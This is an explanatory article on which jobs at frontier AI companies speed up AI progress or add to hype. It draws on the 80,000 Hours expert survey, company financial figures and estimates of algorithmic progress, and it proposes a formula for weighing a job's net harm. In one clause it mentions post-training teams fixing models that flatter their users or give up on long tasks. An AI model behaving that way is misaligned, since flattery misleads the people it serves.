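# Which jobs at AI companies speed up AI or add to hype, and how to judge whether they do net harm

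## What do people at AI companies do, and what does it mean to speed AI up?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of their time. Their staff design training methods, negotiate data-centre contracts, sell software to businesses and answer questions from legislators, and most of this work helps, directly or indirectly, to produce the next, more powerful model. People who regard such models as dangerous therefore disagree about which of these jobs a conscientious person can take. Some would rule out nearly all of them. Others think that one employee changes the pace of AI so little that the good a job does can easily outweigh the harm. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about what an employee contributes and what they contribute to.

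AI companies have grown quickly. Anthropic went from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from the filing for its public share offering, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

### How a company makes a model

A capability is anything an AI system can do, such as writing a working program or finding a weakness in a computer network. Whether the system does what people want is a separate matter, since a model may be able to write malware and still refuse to. Compute is the computing power a company uses to train, test or run its models. It includes the chips that train a new model for months and the chips that answer customers' questions after its release.

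Training has two stages. During pre-training, the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data to predict what comes next. Engineers track its loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Post-training covers all later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). If a user asks for the capital of Peru, a model that has only been pre-trained may continue with more quiz questions, because text of that kind often does, whereas a post-trained model answers "Lima".

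### The jobs

Pre-training researchers spend much of their week running small experiments. They change one thing, such as the model's internal design or the mix of code and web pages in its data, then train small models with and without the change and compare their losses. Loss is useful here because, as Kaplan notes, it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Changes that do well go into the recipe for the next large run, which engineers have to keep going for weeks as chips fail. Post-training teams start from the resulting model. In a week, they might write a new scoring rule for reinforcement learning, compare several candidate versions, or fix a model that flatters its users or gives up on long tasks.

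Both groups need material to train on, and supplying it is now a separate job. Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are simulated settings where a model can practise a task and a program can score the result. An environment might be a copy of a company's code with a fault in it. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the leading companies' open roles in March 2026 for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* They found Anthropic hiring for one team that builds environments and manages outside suppliers of them, and for another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 27 openings for human data work, which includes labelling examples by hand. Its competitors also use this labour, but mostly outsource it or advertise it less openly.

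Infrastructure engineers write the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one job, and some design the chips. OpenAI had 21 openings on its own chip project. Anthropic, which had no such project, wanted engineers to direct outside firms in designing and cooling its data centres, and advertised three legal posts for data-centre contracts. These compute deals involve few staff but very large sums. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's commitment to Google's cloud service alone at about $121.3 billion. Compute is also represented in the company's senior leadership. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) lists one co-founder, Tom Brown, as chief compute officer.

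Evaluation staff write tests of what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. They run the tests on unreleased models and report the results. Safety researchers try to make models behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Some work on interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model. A week of this work may produce a tool that detects a particular kind of deception, or a negative result. Security staff protect the company's systems, especially the models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole a model's weights and had enough chips could run the model without the company's permission.

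The remaining jobs serve people outside the company. Product teams turn a model into something people will pay for, such as a coding assistant, and ship new features every few days. Sales staff find customers and sign contracts. After a sale, a fast-growing group of engineers works inside the customer's business to fit the model to its needs. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work had become the largest category of open roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

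| Share of open roles, March 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 31% (17% a year earlier) | 28% (18% a year earlier) |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% (5% a year earlier) | 17% (11% a year earlier) |
| Research | 12% | 7% |

These job listings show which kinds of staff a company wants more of, but they are only weak evidence of who already works there. A single research listing can lead to ten hires or to none.

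Marketing and communications staff produce launch announcements, advertisements and demonstration videos, and answer journalists. The few fundraisers prepare financial projections and legal documents and meet investors. They bring in money rarely but in large amounts. Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, for example, raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Recruiters search for candidates, arrange interviews and talk people out of rival offers. Policy staff comment on draft laws and brief officials, and at some companies help write the internal rules on what tests a model must pass before release.

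### The cycle of money, compute, models and products

An AI company spends money on compute and staff to train better models, and it builds products on those models. The products and the publicity around them attract customers, investors and job applicants, and the company can then afford a larger round of training. Nearly every job is part of this loop, so even a salesperson can have some effect on how soon the next model appears.

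Compute and staff contribute in combination. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why: researchers who have no chips for their experiments cannot tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and chips are of little use until somebody supplies an idea to test. Karthik Tadepalli borrows a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

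labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work that AI systems do. Under this formula, doubling the labour alone speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.46, and doubling the compute alone by about 1.37. Doubling both doubles the pace. The exponents are one modelling choice among several, but the lesson that each input loses value without the other does not depend on them.

Compute costs far more than staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, EconoTimes reports. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Rijo reports that revenue reached $17.0 billion that quarter, twelve times the figure a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567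 million, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice and at a high price.

The loop also runs the other way, because a company that has ordered its computers years ahead has to keep selling to stay in business. By early November Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Most of its customers pay for what they use, many of them without a long contract, so the company has promised to buy far more than its customers have promised to pay. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the company needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations.

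However, more money does not turn into better models at a fixed rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the original filing, estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the share sale. A company with that much cash may find it harder to get chips or electricity than money. Companies also use compute for things other than research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for companies to disclose how they use their chips, separate research from serving customers, the company's own use of its models, and monitoring. In their invented example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute at a company racing ahead and 20% at one that has agreed to slow down. A popular product can therefore help pay for future chips while using chips that could otherwise go to research now.

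### What "faster" means

Some work lets a company get more out of the compute it already has. Training efficiency is how much capability a company obtains from a given amount of training compute, and it improves with better algorithms and with better data. An essay on software progress from the research group Epoch AI offers an example: DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed about 3% of the compute that had gone into training it. (Somebody had to train BERT beforehand, of course.)

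Effective compute puts hardware and efficiency into a single number:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a company doubles its training compute and also finds methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. So one good idea about training can raise effective compute as much as a new data centre. Multiplying the two gains is a simplification, since some methods bring larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

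Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. If a system able to do most office work would have appeared on 10 June 2030, and one engineer's work brings that forward to 9 June, the engineer has accelerated AI by one day. This definition compares what happens with the engineer in the job to what would have happened otherwise, so a productive employee may cause no acceleration if someone else would have done the same work in the same week.

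Hype is attention or excitement about AI that draws in money, talent or competitors. Here the term covers true claims too, although it usually suggests exaggeration. A video of a model solving a famous mathematical problem is hype if it persuades an investor to fund a rival laboratory, even when the video is genuine.

Speeding up one company doesn't necessarily advance the frontier, meaning the most capable models in the world. If an engineer saves three months at a company that is a year behind the leader, the company gains, but the world's best model arrives on the same day as before unless the leader speeds up in response. Similarly, one company's revenue can grow because it gains ground on a competitor. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, point out that Anthropic's growth came partly from overtaking OpenAI, and they correct for this by adding the two companies'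 revenue together. Combined annualised revenue still rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, so the market itself was growing.

Progress at the leading company moves the frontier directly. Spillover, the effect of one company's progress or publicity on how fast the others move, can then move it further. According to the Epoch AI essay, when an innovation is easy to copy, another laboratory soon catches up. Companies know this and guard their methods. When the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

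That episode also shows the difference between real and apparent speed. AI can progress quickly inside a company while outsiders see little, and a polished launch can convince millions of people that AI has advanced a lot when the underlying model has barely changed. But if investors and rival executives act on that mistaken belief by buying chips and hiring researchers, they can make frontier AI advance faster.

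### Why anyone would mind

The worry about speeding up AI is that nobody yet knows how to make sure very powerful systems will do what people intend. Research on that problem takes time, as does writing laws and training people to enforce them. Each month that AI arrives sooner leaves one month less for this work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, calls this simple argument very powerful. Some people in the industry share the concern. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about controlling such systems, companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

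Others doubt that the systems will be dangerous, or put more weight on the medicines and wealth that faster progress could bring. Still others accept the danger but deny that delay reduces it. They think holding AI back today would create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and money. That stock could make later progress sudden, when the systems are closer to being dangerous and there is less time to adapt.

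## Which jobs have advisers warned against, and how do they judge them?

People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic give opposite advice about working on it. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people with a range of views whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gives their answers in full, identifying each person only by number. The answers date from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, since Expert 11 refers to it as a future model.

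The answers come from eleven hand-picked people, so they don't show how common a view is. Because these people are anonymous, readers also can't tell which of them work for an AI company or own shares in one. But readers can check an argument without knowing who made it, and the answers contain most of the arguments that people still use.

### The range of answers

Expert 5, the harshest, thinks nobody has a plan for surviving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, so nobody should give the field anything to build on. Expert 5 objects to publishing advances, releasing models or source code, drawing attention to the techniques behind a closed product, showing off abilities that excite newcomers, and making AI companies look so profitable that other people want to start one. These all do harm by leading others to copy, invest or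 join. Expert 5 therefore accepts some AI jobs, provided the employer doesn't advance the state of the art, keeps its research closed and attracts no new entrants.

Expert 3 is nearly as pessimistic and uses an example to show why time matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that humanity has only five years between the first AGI and disaster. Five years of work with an AGI would solve half the problem. The other half would need 10 years of work before the first AGI, and faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for it. Expert 3 makes an exception for research done strictly in private by a team that understands the danger and can hold back an unsafe system, but thinks most teams that promise secrecy will publish too much at first and become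 secretive too late.

Expert 9 says the field is small and its best researchers and engineers each account for a large amount of progress, so when one of them chooses safety over capabilities, it both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. Expert 9 also tells candidates to look at the team as well as the company. Some companies with a bad reputation among safety advocates have teams that care about alignment, and some that talk a lot about safety have large teams working on acceleration.

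Expert 10 agrees that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but thinks one engineer or researcher usually makes little difference. Better safety research at the company, more influence for the company, and the employee's own skills and contacts can easily outweigh the harm. Expert 8 takes a similar view and compares one newcomer with the roughly 6,000 authors at a leading conference. That comparison treats the newcomer as an average author, whereas Expert 9 is thinking of the very best, so both experts could be right.

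Expert 1 wishes the companies would slow down, but would encourage most junior technical people to accept an offer if the work suits them, because what they learn will probably do more good than their small contribution to capabilities does harm. The exceptions are certain jobs, usually senior ones, that have an unusually large effect on capabilities overall, such as fundraising and communications work that creates hype about a company's results. A good fundraiser can raise enough money to employ many researchers, and the skill is of little use in a safety project. Expert 1 thinks such jobs are likely to be bad unless the person really backs the company and shares its views on safety.

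Seniority can also count in a job's favour. Expert 4 would support a very senior capabilities job for someone who will use it to push for work on catastrophic risk, but would oppose a junior job taken for that purpose, presumably because junior staff have little influence. Expert 4 approves of capabilities work for people who only want to learn, if they keep friends who worry about AI risk and keep reading about it. Otherwise they may come to think the risk is overblown without having heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

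Expert 11 cares most about whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) can deal honestly with each other and with the public. If they can, they may be able to agree on rules and stop smaller developers from acting rashly. Expert 11 therefore thinks a capabilities job at a large company is probably good if the employee builds that trust. The suggested measure is lowering by 1%, without deception, one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it after building transformative AI first. A tenth of that might be too little to justify the job, and ten times as much would be plenty. Nobody could measure such a small change in a company's private suspicions, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much Expert 11 expects from an employee. Expert 11 thinks people who doubt their ability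 to judge such relationships should stay out of capabilities research.

The two shortest replies fall between these positions. Expert 7 advises being sceptical of capabilities research by default, but makes an exception for work that brings some other large benefit. Expert 2 thinks a complete solution to safety needs some research that also advances capabilities, such as amplification, in which people use AI helpers to supervise more capable AI.

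Expert 6 is the most specific about which technical work to avoid. Bottleneck work is work on whatever currently limits progress towards AGI, and Expert 6 thinks the largest category is making large models that understand the world more efficient to train. That covers better model designs and hardware, better optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training) and methods that let chips calculate with less precise numbers. Expert 6 would avoid this work unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards, even when it would help someone's career. Expert 1 would let a junior engineer take such a job to learn, so the two would probably disagree about an offer from a training-efficiency team. Expert 6 is much more relaxed about applied projects and most academic research, and tells students not to worry.

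### What 80,000 Hours recommends

The organisation used these answers, and two later surveys, for its own guide to working at frontier companies. 80,000 Hours recommends four groups of jobs there:

- technical safety research and engineering, including alignment, interpretability and the study of how AI could cause harm
- some governance research and advocacy
- designing the company's rules for releasing models safely
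- information security, such as protecting model weights from theft

People in these jobs work on the dangers directly, so they can reduce risk even if their employer is making things worse overall. For example, preventing the theft of a powerful model is probably useful even at a reckless company. According to the guide, this isn't true of communications, where the value of the work depends on the company and what it does.

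They advise readers to avoid most other jobs, including research and engineering aimed at more powerful models, as well as business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations. They make an exception for people who trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good", which is a high bar and leaves the judgement to the applicant. 80,000 Hours suggests judging a company by its costly actions, such as large safety budgets, because its staff are selected for believing in its decisions.

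The advisers' rule of thumb is to refuse work if one of its primary effects is to accelerate transformative AI, for as long as nobody knows how to build it safely. They call this rule "pretty reasonable" but not always decisive. It is easy to apply, since most people can say what their job is mainly for, but it ignores how large a job's effects are. It rules out recruiting a few sales staff, which may advance AI by minutes, but allows safety research that makes models much more useful, which may advance AI by weeks.

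80,000 Hours has made its guide more cautious since first publishing it. The 2023 original, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed among the advantages "many roles" with high potential for reducing risk and the chance to shape a company's approach to governance. The August 2024 rewrite has "some roles" instead, and says that hopes of changing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours explained when introducing the new version that events of the previous year had made the organisation more concerned. The guide describes two such events at OpenAI. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and the board was replaced. Senior safety staff also resigned over a lack of support, reportedly including a failure to provide computing power that the company had publicly promised them.

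In early September 2026, the guide listed its last substantial update as August 2024, with only small edits since. Its list of leading companies dates from the summer of 2024. The guide also rates work done after pre-training as less likely to accelerate AI than building larger models, a judgement made before reinforcement learning became as important as it is now.

80,000 Hours has changed its mind about timing, though. In July 2026 its job board stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager considers it quite plausible that transformative AI will arrive within five years and describes an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The announcement contains no new advice on capabilities jobs.

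Shorter timelines affect that advice because they weaken the case for taking a harmful job now in order to do good later. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd calculates that someone who spends a year on training and becomes 20% more productive needs roughly four or five years to make up the lost time. Todd still favours such training, because he thinks many people can gain more than 20% and useful work will remain after AGI arrives. But a junior engineer who follows Expert 1's advice and spends three years on capabilities work has much less time to make up for it if the critical period begins in five years than if it begins in twenty.

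### The case for never joining

Joe Rogero advises against every job at frontier AI companies. He works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. Several software engineers had asked him whether to work at a frontier company, and in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025) he writes that his answer is always no.

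He argues that the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and he thinks none of them is on track to control such machines. He concludes that helping with that research is, as a very strong default, one of the worst mistakes a person can make. He extends this to safety jobs at the companies, because commercial pressure affects which safety projects survive. He thinks most of this safety work leaves the hard problems unsolved and either makes the next model more useful or gives the company an excuse to carry on.

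Rogero then responds to the usual reasons for making an exception. To people who want to be on the inside so they can raise the alarm, he replies that companies will keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, that a person can usually blow the whistle only once, and that no single event may look alarming enough to outsiders. To those who want to learn, he replies that anyone who can get a machine-learning research job at a frontier company is already good enough to do valuable research elsewhere, and that these companies offer little mentoring. This contradicts Expert 1, although it applies better to experienced researchers than to junior engineers, whom nonprofits may be slower to hire.

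Rogero objects mostly to the employer. He supports many kinds of alignment research, though he expects most of them to fail, and he thinks many would advance capabilities very little or not at all. He would rather people did this work at independent research groups or went into policy.

Rogero's argument is strong if, as he believes, safety work inside the companies has almost no chance of succeeding, because even a small acceleration would then outweigh the benefit. If the work has a moderate chance, "always no" doesn't follow, and one has to compare each job's benefit with the acceleration it causes. His rule also doesn't distinguish between someone who leads pre-training and someone who protects the weights from thieves, although their effects on the pace of AI must differ enormously.

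### Turning the questions into an estimate

Expert 6 offers a way to make that comparison. In this expert's view, the idea that capabilities work is bad because it brings AGI closer is right on average and too crude to be much use. Expert 6 asks six questions about a piece of work instead:

1. Does it bring AGI closer directly? Bottleneck work does, but it counts for less if it only suits today's hardware or if other people are doing nearly the same thing.
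2. Does it lead others to do more bottleneck work, or to spend more on training large models? It might also draw people into alignment.
3. Does it change how sudden later progress will be? Spending more now could use up some of the overhang, so that spending grows more slowly around the time of AGI and the world has longer with models that are nearly as capable.
4. Does it affect the risk that AI pursues the wrong goals? Some work makes a model more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world, which Expert 6 regards as a main source of that risk.
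5. Does it help alignment research? Some experiments need capable models, and such models may do part of the research themselves. Theoretical work often doesn't need them.
6. How will the company use the work, and whom will it tell? Secrecy can remove much of the harm, but it can break down, and it keeps useful results from safety researchers elsewhere.

A simple formula can hold the answers. None of the advisers uses it, and the arrangement is this reference's own:

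**net effect = b − v × (c × k × s)**

| Factor | Meaning | What Expert 6 would ask |
|---|---|---|
| c | Days of progress the worker adds at the company | Is this bottleneck work? |
| k | The share of c that would not have happened anyway, from 0 to 1 | Are others doing nearly the same? |
| s | Days the world's frontier moves for each extra day at the company | Will others copy it or invest more? Will the company publish it? |
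| v | Harm done by one day of acceleration; negative if an earlier date is safer | Will later progress be less sudden? |
| b | All other good the job does, minus any other harm | Does it make AI safer or help alignment research? |

The part in brackets is the number of days by which the job brings the whole frontier forward. In an example with invented numbers, an engineer's work in one year puts the leading company four days ahead (c = 4). The company would have made half of that gain without the engineer (k = 0.5), and the frontier moves half a day for each day the company gains (s = 0.5). The engineer therefore brings the frontier forward by 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 day.

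Comparing this with the good the job does requires v and b to be in the same unit, such as a change in the probability of catastrophe. If a year's delay would lower that probability by one percentage point, a day's delay would lower it by about 27 in a million, and the engineer needs to do at least that much good in other ways to break even. Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower it by ten percentage points would require ten times as much good from the engineer. Someone who thinks an earlier date is safer would consider the job good even if b is zero.

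Because c, k and s multiply, one very small factor makes the acceleration small. For an engineer at a company far behind the leader, that factor is usually s. Errors multiply too, so if each factor could be half or double the guess, the true product could be anywhere from an eighth of the estimate to eight times it. A candidate should therefore try a low and a high value for each factor before trusting the result.

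The formula fits some jobs better than others. A publicist may add almost nothing to progress at their own company and still persuade a rival's investors to spend billions. In that case, estimating the effect on the frontier directly is easier than splitting it into c and s. The value of a day may also change over time, which a single v for the whole job would miss. Expert 8, for example, believes that bringing AGI closer today does little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being well placed nearer the critical period.

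Some people also have a moral objection that applies whatever the value of b. Expert 5 regards spreading capabilities as unacceptable on any ethical theory, whatever good might come of it. Someone who believes it is wrong to help build something dangerous will want to know whether a job counts as helping, and may not care how many days it adds.

### Where the advisers disagree

The advisers agree most about spillovers. Experts 3, 5 and 6 all think capabilities work is worse when others can learn from it, and none of the eleven argues for publishing capabilities advances. Expert 1's warning about hype and Expert 5's about exciting new entrants concern the same kind of spillover, although Expert 1 is far more open to jobs at these companies.

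Experts 9 and 10 disagree about c partly because they have different workers in mind, and evidence about how much one engineer contributes could narrow their disagreement. The same is true of k. Expert 8 expects the industry's money to advance capabilities with or without a few worried newcomers, while 80,000 Hours finds the argument that someone else would do the job anyway weak.

The largest disagreement is about v and how much safety work at a company adds to b. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd attributes much of the dispute to people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Those who think catastrophe is very likely and alignment research is hopeless want an indefinite pause, and think working at the companies is useless or harmful. People who think AI will come anyway and humanity will probably survive are much keener on these jobs, because they hope to improve the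 odds a little.

A high chance of catastrophe doesn't by itself make v large. If disaster were certain whatever the date, an extra day would give people one more day of life without changing the odds. The extra day lowers the risk only if people can use it, for example to solve part of the alignment problem or negotiate a pause. Two people who both put the risk at 50% can therefore have very different estimates of v. Expert 4 considers the arguments for and against a shorter wait comparable in size and advises against confidence in any answer. A shorter wait leaves less time for alignment and governance, and for careful people to reach senior positions, but it may also mean that fewer organisations are building AGI at the decisive moment. Its geopolitical effects could help or harm.

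Candidates are also likely to overestimate b. Todd points out that it is convenient for them to conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He wants applicants to have a concrete plan and a reason why they can carry it out only at that company.

Knowing that a job is in "capabilities" or "safety" helps little, because so much depends on v and b. Expert 6 thinks you can tell little about whether a project is good or bad from labelling it "capabilities" at a glance, and Expert 8 finds the distinction sensible in theory but often useless in practice. An engineer on a capabilities team may spend a year adapting software to a chip that the company soon abandons, which doesn't advance the frontier. A safety team can also do harm. Expert 8's example is a fix that hides the evidence of a deeper problem, or encourages a company to release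 a model it would otherwise have thought too risky.

Expert 9 thinks much promising alignment research also helps capabilities, but capabilities research rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. The label is therefore weak evidence about b, because people usually get more of what they are aiming for. It is very little evidence about c, k or s, which depend on the actual work, who else is doing it and who hears about the results. The job can also change after someone applies. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that suggested other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

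## Which kinds of technical work move the frontier most?

Expert 6 worries most about work that makes large models cheaper to train, while 80,000 Hours is less worried about work done after pre-training. Whether they are right depends on where AI progress comes from. If progress came almost entirely from buying more chips, a researcher's ideas would add few days of progress at the company (a small c in the formula), while the engineers who get new data centres running would add many more. If it came mostly from better training material, the people who write tasks and collect examples would matter most.

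Researchers usually divide progress into more compute, better algorithms and better data. Algorithms here include the model's design and training procedure. Compute is the easiest to count. Researchers measure algorithms and data together as software progress, which is the growth in training efficiency. Fourfold progress in a year means that the same capability takes a quarter of the training compute it took a year earlier. Many papers call software progress "algorithmic progress", a name that Epoch AI considers misleading because much of the gain may come from data.

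Compute, algorithms and data are hard to separate because companies improve them all at once and each affects the others. A new model design may help only in large training runs, and better data can make extra compute more useful. Some progress can also be counted twice, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, illustrates. Suppose a company gets 60% of the calculations its chips could theoretically perform. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a problem, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company sees a software gain of 1.5 times, while an outsider sees only that it bought more compute. Anyone who counts both the extra chips and the software gain counts some of the progress twice.

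### Two ways to measure software progress

One way to measure software progress is to pick a score on a test, list the models that have reached it, and plot the compute that went into each model against its release date. The lowest points show the least compute needed to reach that score at each date, and the slope of a line through them gives the rate of progress. Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. Epoch AI treats lines that imply 30,000-fold progress a year as obvious outliers.

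The other method fits an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, which gave each model a single capability score. They then assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

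The estimate of software progress depends heavily on k. A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so more of the improvement must come from software. The Llama 2 family alone implies software progress by a factor of about 4 per year, and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of about 20. Across all three families, Ho and colleagues get a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Both methods also miss part of the software progress in post-training, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used and publish even less about post-training. They overstate progress when companies tune models to do well on popular tests. Some statistical estimates also treat every company's software as equally good at any given date. This understates the rate of progress if the companies with the most compute also have the best software. It exaggerates the rate if companies with less compute tend to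 have better software, and Epoch AI accepts that the true rate could be nine times slower than one well-known estimate.

### How fast is software progress?

For some years, the usual answer was that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. That figure came from a 2024 Epoch AI paper on pre-training between 2012 and 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's 2026 essay collects newer estimates of the yearly reduction, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold with error bars included. Its author guesses about 10-fold including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but says this guess could easily change.

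The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gets higher numbers for a narrower question. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly companies learn to match an existing model with less compute. It fits a trend line for each of about a dozen scores on a popular index, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median line gives 16 times a year, and a weighted average gives nearly 60. The individual lines range from about 2 times a year at one score to about 30,000 at another.

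A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two inefficient models caused its high estimates. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 both used a lot of compute for what they could do, so later models beat them easily. The commenter withdrew that claim after the author reran the analysis without them, which lowered the average to 44× per year but left the median at 16×. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned for the tests. The method also counts the training compute that reasoning models save but not the extra compute they use for each answer.

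| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Epoch AI paper | about 3× | | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6× | 1–50× | Leading models, scored on many tests |
| Epoch AI essay | about 10× | 2–50× | All training, one author's guess |
| Institute's catch-up analysis | 16× or 57× | 2–200×, around the author's overall guess of 20× | Matching existing models, 2023–2025 |

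Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's output. The highest estimates therefore reflect how quickly rivals can follow more than how much researchers at the leading company add.

### Many small improvements and two large ones

An older Epoch AI figure implies that better software made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the many small improvements that might add up to this gain, but couldn't find enough of them.

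They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component of a model, or replace it with an older version, to see how much it contributed. They took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and varied its optimiser, its method of tracking word order and other features. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and the common schedules for adjusting the learning rate performed almost equally well.

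The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design with the transformer, predicts a model 21.7 times as efficient, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Anyone estimating c from a list of achievements could therefore overestimate it, because an improvement that saves 20% on its own may save much less once the company combines it with everyone else's.

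Gundlach and colleagues then trained the older design, called an LSTM, alongside the transformer at increasing sizes. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated the gap at about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. The gap between a modern transformer and one that lacked most of the improvements made since 2017 barely changed with size.

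Gundlach and colleagues call improvements like the transformer scale-dependent, meaning that they save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. They identified one other important case, a correction to the rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training data. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others, written before he co-founded Anthropic, recommended too little data, and the "Chinchilla" paper corrected this in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit by assuming that companies had followed first one rule and then the other.

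Finally, they extended the trends to a typical notable training run of 2023. At that size, the move from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the corrected planning rule by 3.7, and everything else together by 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, or a gain of 2.1 times a year. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000 might come from better data, errors in the trends or many small improvements that they didn't test.

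Estimates of how fast AI methods improve depend on which older model they are compared with. Suppose a company adopts the transformer, then invents nothing for years while its training runs grow. Its methods would seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but not when compared with its own earlier transformers. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can have efficiency growth of 63% a year or of zero, depending on the comparison. Some of the progress that seems to come from researchers' ideas may therefore be due to the people who paid for, built and ran the larger computers.

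But the trends come from very small experiments. The largest transformer had about 29 million weights, while frontier models have many billions. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude. That version covered larger training runs than the revision does, and put the total at more than 20,000 times instead of 3,360. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would also change the total a lot. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers well and almost no time doing the same for LSTMs, so some of the gap may reflect that difference in experience.

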